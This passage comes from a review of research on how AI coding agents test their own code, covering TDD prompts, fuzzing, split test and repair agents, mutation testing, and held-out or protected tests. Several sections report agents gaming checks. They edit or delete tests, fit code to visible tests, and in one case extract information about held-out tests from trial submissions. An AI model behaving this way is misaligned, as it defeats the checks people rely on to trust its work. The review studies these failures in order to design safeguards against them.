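| Audit the finished code | Audited it in 152 runs, and in 151 reported a problem and changed something |

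Agents told to use test-driven development, which means writing a failing test before the code that makes it pass, did worse than agents given no testing instructions. They also did worse on a second task, based on the email protocol IMAP. They had at least one failing test before writing substantial code in 67 of their 160 runs, while agents without testing instructions never did. But their tests more often used easy inputs, such as four identical data streams.

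The agents mostly used formal tools to prove things that had no bearing on the likely bugs. In one run, an agent proved that three numbers lay between zero and a limit by assuming that they did. In another, a tool called Alloy found a case where an 8-bit number would overflow. The Rust program used 64-bit numbers, so the overflow couldn't happen, but the agent complicated its code to prevent it.

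Fuzzing, or running a program on many random inputs, showed more promise. Random bytes are almost never valid Zstd data, so most agents repeatedly tested the same few lines that reject bad input. In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agent generated random inputs with a valid structure, and about half of those 10 runs found real bugs. Ten runs is a very small sample, and these agents may also have done better work in other ways.

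Skills written by other people didn't help. The official skill for Hegel, another property-based testing library, raised the cost by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting, with no gain in correctness. Agents given a popular Rust testing skill scored almost as well as those given no instruction, but only because of 16 runs in which the agent opened the skill late or not at all and passed every hidden test. The runs that the skill did influence scored below average.

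Luu's own short skill ranked first. Its instructions were to list likely mistakes before writing any code and, for each one, find a check whose result would differ if the code contained that mistake. They also included running independent checks in a fresh session, which agents almost never did. Agents didn't always find a revealing check, and the run with the palindromic test described earlier used this skill. A test on the bits 0110 passes whether or not the program reverses them, so it missed a fault that 0100 would have exposed.

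The ranking deserves little weight. If all 30 conditions had the same true success rate of 50%, with 160 runs each, chance alone would typically put the best near 58% and the worst near 42%. Luu published the results himself, left out most of the experimental details, and warns readers not to conclude much from the order. His descriptions of what the agents did are more useful, although they come from one model and mainly one program.

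Some prompts do change which bugs agents catch. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 pairs of real changes in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first. In one pair, a contributor changed the testing tool Pytest to recognise Python environments by a marker file. Environments made with the package manager conda don't contain that file, and 23 days later users were reporting breakage.

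Eleven models attempted the first change in each pair. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks but also avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect to them, the average success rate was 91.2%, so the difficulty was mostly in thinking of the problem. Claude Opus 5's rate of complete, defect-free work was 24.5%, and a prompt to anticipate problems raised it by 11.3 percentage points. However, such prompts often lowered success on the original task, and popular code-review skills brought no improvement.

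### One agent writes the test, another repairs the code

A scaffold can enforce what an instruction only requests. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, split bug repair between two agents that work in separate conversations:

1. The test agent reads the bug report and the old code. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks, including other readings of the report that it considered and rejected.
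2. The scaffold runs the test on a clean copy of the old code. If the test passes there or doesn't run properly, the agent can try again, up to five submissions in all.
3. The repair agent writes a first patch without the test.
4. The scaffold applies the patch and the test to another clean copy and returns the output. The repair agent can't read the test's code or change it.
5. If the test fails, the repair agent can revise its patch up to five times. It can also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong. A pass ends the run immediately.

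If no test fails properly on the old code, the repair agent's first patch stands.

In one Django task, a function had to check the type of an argument called `real_apps` whenever the caller supplied one. The first patch missed a case:

```python
if real_apps:              # first patch: skips the check for an empty list
if real_apps is not None:  # revised patch: includes the empty list
```

The test agent chose an empty list as its input, which the first version never checked because Python treats an empty list as false. The test failed, and that led to the revised line. In another task, the repair agent had edited the wrong part of the documentation tool Sphinx. The test output showed the type `dict(str, str)` split at its comma, so the agent moved to the code that did the splitting. Its final patch passed the hidden tests but kept the useless first edit, which didn't make any test fail.

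### How good the tests have to be

Both agents used the small open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and the researchers trained each for its role. The test agent first learned from 5,000 recorded runs of a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, with larger rewards for telling correct patches from incorrect ones. The measure was

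balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of incorrect patches that fail)

A test that passes all four correct patches and fails three of four incorrect ones scores ½ × (1 + 0.75), or about 0.88, and earns half the full reward. A test that passes every patch scores 0.5 and earns a fifth of the full reward. Training therefore favoured tests with a high likelihood ratio over tests that only reproduce the bug.

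During training, the repair agent got feedback from one of the developers' own tests. A patch that passed this test but failed the rest of the hidden tests received a reward of 0.2. A patch that passed all of them received 1.5 on the first attempt or 1.0 after revision, so the agent had little to gain from passing only the feedback test.

The next table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. In the table, a test is valid if it fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix.

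| Source of the test | Tasks with a valid test | Solved, untrained repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test supplied | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The developers | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The two trained agents together solved 72.6% of the tasks, 11.4 percentage points more than the untrained repair agent solved without a supplied test. Training the repair agent added 7.1 of those points, and the generated tests added the other 4.3.

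Tests from the untrained model lowered the scores of both versions of the repair agent by almost four points, even though the scaffold had confirmed that every test it used failed on the old code. A test with a wrong expected value can keep failing on a good patch until the agent breaks the patch. By rough linear interpolation between the two Qwen rows, the tests would break even if they were valid for about 41% to 45% of tasks. This suggests that a team should measure how often its test writer produces valid tests before requiring another agent to pass them.

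The test agent was trained only on Python projects and might not meet that standard in other languages. In Rust, 66.7% of its tests were valid, compared with 58.3% in C++, 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java. Tao and colleagues didn't measure repairs in those languages.

Good tests also helped less on harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in both roles without extra training, improved from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The developers' tests would have raised the Pro score to 73.4%. A typical Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for a Verified task, so a generated test aimed at a single behaviour probably leaves more of the task unchecked.

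The experiment compares good, poor and absent tests. It has no condition in which one agent wrote both the test and the patch under the same rules, or in which the repair agent could edit the test. Separating test writing from repair is a sensible precaution, but the experiment does not measure how much the separation itself contributes. Tao and colleagues also point out that two agents with separate conversations can still misread a report in the same way, and that the full system uses more computation than the baseline.

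### Why imperfect tests can still help

Another system, *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), improved repairs even though most of its tests were wrong. An agent expanded each bug report into a structured requirement, with headings such as the steps to reproduce the bug, the expected behaviour and the likely cause. An agent then wrote a patch from the requirement and, separately, ten test scripts. The patch's score was the share of the scripts it passed. If it failed any, an agent looked for contradictions, omissions and ambiguities in the requirement and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The final patch came from the requirement with the highest score.

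Kuang and colleagues counted a script as correct if it reproduced the bug on the old code, passed on the code with the developers' fix, and contained no regression test that failed on either version. They also tried the system with a language model judging the requirement instead of the tests. Each row below covers 100 tasks.

| Tasks and model | Correct scripts, written directly | Correct scripts, fourth round | Solved, scored by tests | Solved, scored by a model |
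|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 37% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen-Plus | 15.1% | 56.1% | 24% | 18% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.9% | 36.8% | 46% | 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen-Plus | 13.3% | 47.7% | 32% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.6% | 30.5% | 21% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen-Plus | 10.4% | 44.0% | 15% | 11% |

Scoring by tests raised the share of tasks solved in every row, by an average of 7.7 percentage points, even though most of the scripts were incorrect in five of the six rows.

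The way the system uses its tests probably explains this. Suppose four of ten scripts are sound, three fail on every patch because of some unrelated mistake, and three pass on every patch because they check nothing. A correct patch passes seven scripts and an incorrect one passes three, so the system ranks the correct patch higher. The six bad scripts don't affect the ranking because they give both patches the same results. If an agent instead had to satisfy one script picked at random, that script would separate the two patches only 40% of the time.

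The ranking fails when too many scripts share the patch's mistake. If five scripts misread the requirement the same way an incorrect patch does and four are sound, the incorrect patch beats a correct one by five to four. This could happen here because the patch and all ten scripts come from the same requirement. The agents also rewrite the scripts each round, so the score can rise because the scripts fit the patch better, even if the patch hasn't improved. The models are now old, and with 100 tasks per benchmark, the results have wide margins of error.

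### What each safeguard catches

The table compares the frozen test with several other checks that depend less on a good test writer. "Controlled evidence" means an experiment that compared results with and without the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate agent writes a test that the repair agent can't change | The repair agent fits the test to its own code | Both agents misread the request, or the test is simply wrong | Good tests helped and poor ones harmed, but nobody has isolated the separation |
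| Confirm that a test fails on the old code | The test never reaches the bug | The test expects the wrong result or covers one example | Fewer irrelevant passes, no detectable rise in solved tasks |
| Run an "unrelated" failure on the starting code | The agent dismisses a fault it has just caused | Faults left by earlier requests | **None** |
| Mutation testing | The test runs the code but checks too little | Bugs already in the program | Tests catch more artificial faults, but nobody has shown that agents' finished code improves |
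| Held-out tests | The code fits only the visible tests | Whatever the held-out tests also miss | Reporting their failures to agents raised completion |
| Protected test files | The agent edits or deletes a test | Code written for particular tests, and outdated tests | Less cheating, depending on the model |
| People set the expected values | The program and test share a misreading | Cases nobody raises, and people's own mistakes | One study with 15 programmers on small tasks |

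### Running checks on the old code

An agent can first run a new test on the old code to see whether it fails. In Xu and Wu's replay study, telling agents the result reduced the share of submissions backed only by irrelevant passes. In Tao and colleagues' system, the test agent is told that such a failure is "necessary but not sufficient". For the `kernS` bug, for example, a test that wrongly expects `3*x/(x-1)` fails on the old code because the function crashes before it returns anything, but the test will also reject the correct fix.

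The scaffold has to check why a test failed. A missing package or a timeout is not evidence about the bug, and Tao and colleagues don't count either as a failure of the code. An assertion that fails on the reported behaviour is better evidence, if its expected value is right.

Running the tests on the old code can also show whether the agent's change caused a failure, though agents in the study by Wang and colleagues rarely did this. In one run described in *ANTE* (2026), the agent ran the tests without its change and found that 13 still failed, all because of errors from a network service.

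Comparing test results from before and after a change can go wrong. In a Pytest task described in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), an agent backed up its edited files and replaced them with the old versions to run the tests. A shell error stopped the command before any test ran, so the file meant to hold the old results was empty. The agent noticed, restored its patch from the backup and ran the comparison again. An agent that took the empty file to mean "no failures" would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and one that stopped before restoring the patch would have lost it. A scaffold can prevent that loss by running the old code in a separate folder.

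An agent can run a failing test on the starting code to check whether the failure is old, but an old failure may still reveal a fault that matters. When an agent handles a series of requests, the starting code contains the agent's own earlier mistakes, and the failures they cause will look old. In the lkml chain, Claude Fable 5 made this comparison correctly and then broke working code to satisfy two outdated tests. No controlled experiment has measured whether requiring the comparison leads to better code.

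### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how much a set of tests would notice. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with a small artificial fault called a mutant, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant dies if a test fails on it and survives if they all pass. Then

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

The Zstd calculation from earlier shows what a survivor means. Suppose the program is correct and a mutant replaces the last plus sign with an OR:

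```python
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00    # program
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00    # mutant
```

A test with both bytes set to zero expects 32,512 and passes with either the original addition or the mutant's OR. The mutant survives, so the tests evidently don't distinguish the two operations. Adding a test with byte2 = 1 and an expected value of 32,768 kills the mutant.

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) measured how well a model closes such gaps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for four Python modules, five times each. A tool then listed the surviving mutants, and the same model used the list to write tests to kill them. The added tests killed 78% of the surviving mutants on average (95% confidence interval 59% to 94%). These extra kills must come from the added tests because the rounds started from a fixed set of initial tests.

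In a pilot comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra killed a larger share than Claude Sonnet 5, by about 18 percentage points, and cost less than a fifth as much. Technical failures in one of the two set-ups account for part of that difference. An earlier version of the analysis reported a very large gap between the models, almost entirely because a limit on output length cut off the wordier model's replies. Otterson, the sole author, registered both experiments in advance and published the data. He discloses that he had an AI assistant draft the paper.

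Mutation testing treats the current program as correct. If the program already contains the mistaken OR, the mutant is the correct version. A test that expects the buggy answer of 32,512 for byte2 = 1 fails on that mutant, which counts as a kill and raises the score. Otterson's procedure also discards any new test that fails on the unmodified program. This works when the program is known to be correct, but on an agent's unfinished work it would discard the test that reveals the bug.

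The mutants may also be too easy. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), mutants from a common rule-based tool, the one Otterson used, exposed a gap in existing tests only 4.4% of the time on HumanEval. Mutants written by Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 12.2% of the time when the model couldn't see the tests and 87.8% when it could. Tests can therefore score well against simple mutants and still have many gaps.

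There is some evidence that mutation testing helps find ordinary bugs. *Test vs Mutant* reports that MuTAP, an earlier system that also gave surviving mutants back to a model, improved bug detection on short problems and on students' faulty programs. But agents seldom ran a real mutation test when Luu's prompt asked for one, so the scaffold would have to run it.

### Tests the agent can't see or change

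A team can keep some of its tests away from the agent and run them on the finished code. This guards against code fitted to the visible tests, a problem Zhao and colleagues measured with SpecBench. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* provides the best evidence that using the results helps, since agents completed more chains when they received a bare message that their work had failed.

Held-out tests can also save money on other checks. *EvilGenie* found that no program with hardcoded answers to a sound problem passed all the held-out tests, so it suggests running these tests first and sending fewer programs to a model judge. This filter would still let through partial solutions that happen to pass every held-out test.

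Withholding tests has a drawback, since agents solved fewer ordinary tasks when Zhong and colleagues hid them. Held-out tests also become less independent with use, because the agent learns something about them from each reported failure. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used trial submissions to extract such information. A team that reports failures repeatedly needs another set of tests whose results it never reports to the agent.

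Protecting the test files lets the agent read the tests but removes the simplest way to cheat, which is to edit them. Zhong and colleagues restored the original files before scoring, so any edits had no effect. This avoided the downside of hiding the tests, but agents could still write code to fit them.

A complete ban on edits is often impractical. In Dhuri's experiment, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, because the tasks asked for new tests. He used a narrower screen that looked for three signs:

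- the agent removed an assertion from an existing test file;
- it added a marker that skips a test;
- its version of the project passed while the original tests failed on the same code.

Running the old test files against the new code reveals changes in behaviour, and a person can then decide whether each one was intended. An old test that fails doesn't prove tampering. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) notes that in projects which test every change automatically, a commit that leaves an old test failing doesn't reach the main version, so developers who deliberately change behaviour update the affected test in the same commit.

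Neither the screen nor a protected file catches a test that is out of date but still passes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a change that affected the line breaks in a program's output. An existing test called `unwrap` removed the line breaks before comparing, so it passed both before and after the change, and none of the agents examined updated it.

### Expected values from people

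If the agent has misread the request, the right answer has to come from someone who knows what the user wanted. Writing tests would take the user a lot of time, but approving or rejecting a proposed answer is quick. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a system that works this way. A model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It shows the user a test for such an input and discards the candidates that conflict with the user's response.

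*Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates this with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The request doesn't specify what to do with repeated elements. An invented test can show the choice:

```python
common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]       # yes
common([1, 1, 2], [1, 1, 3]) == [1, 1]       # no: list each element once
```

A user who rejects the second line settles a question that the original request left open. The approved test also stays in the project, where it can catch later regressions.

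In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported less mental effort. A larger evaluation replaced people with an idealised stand-in for a user. Up to five answers from the stand-in raised the share of correct first programs by 46 percentage points on average, across four models and two collections of Python problems. However, real users sometimes approve a wrong value or don't know the right one.

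TiCoder also depends on the candidate programs producing different outputs. If every program lists repeated elements twice, no input will reveal a difference in how they handle repeats, and the user is never asked about it.
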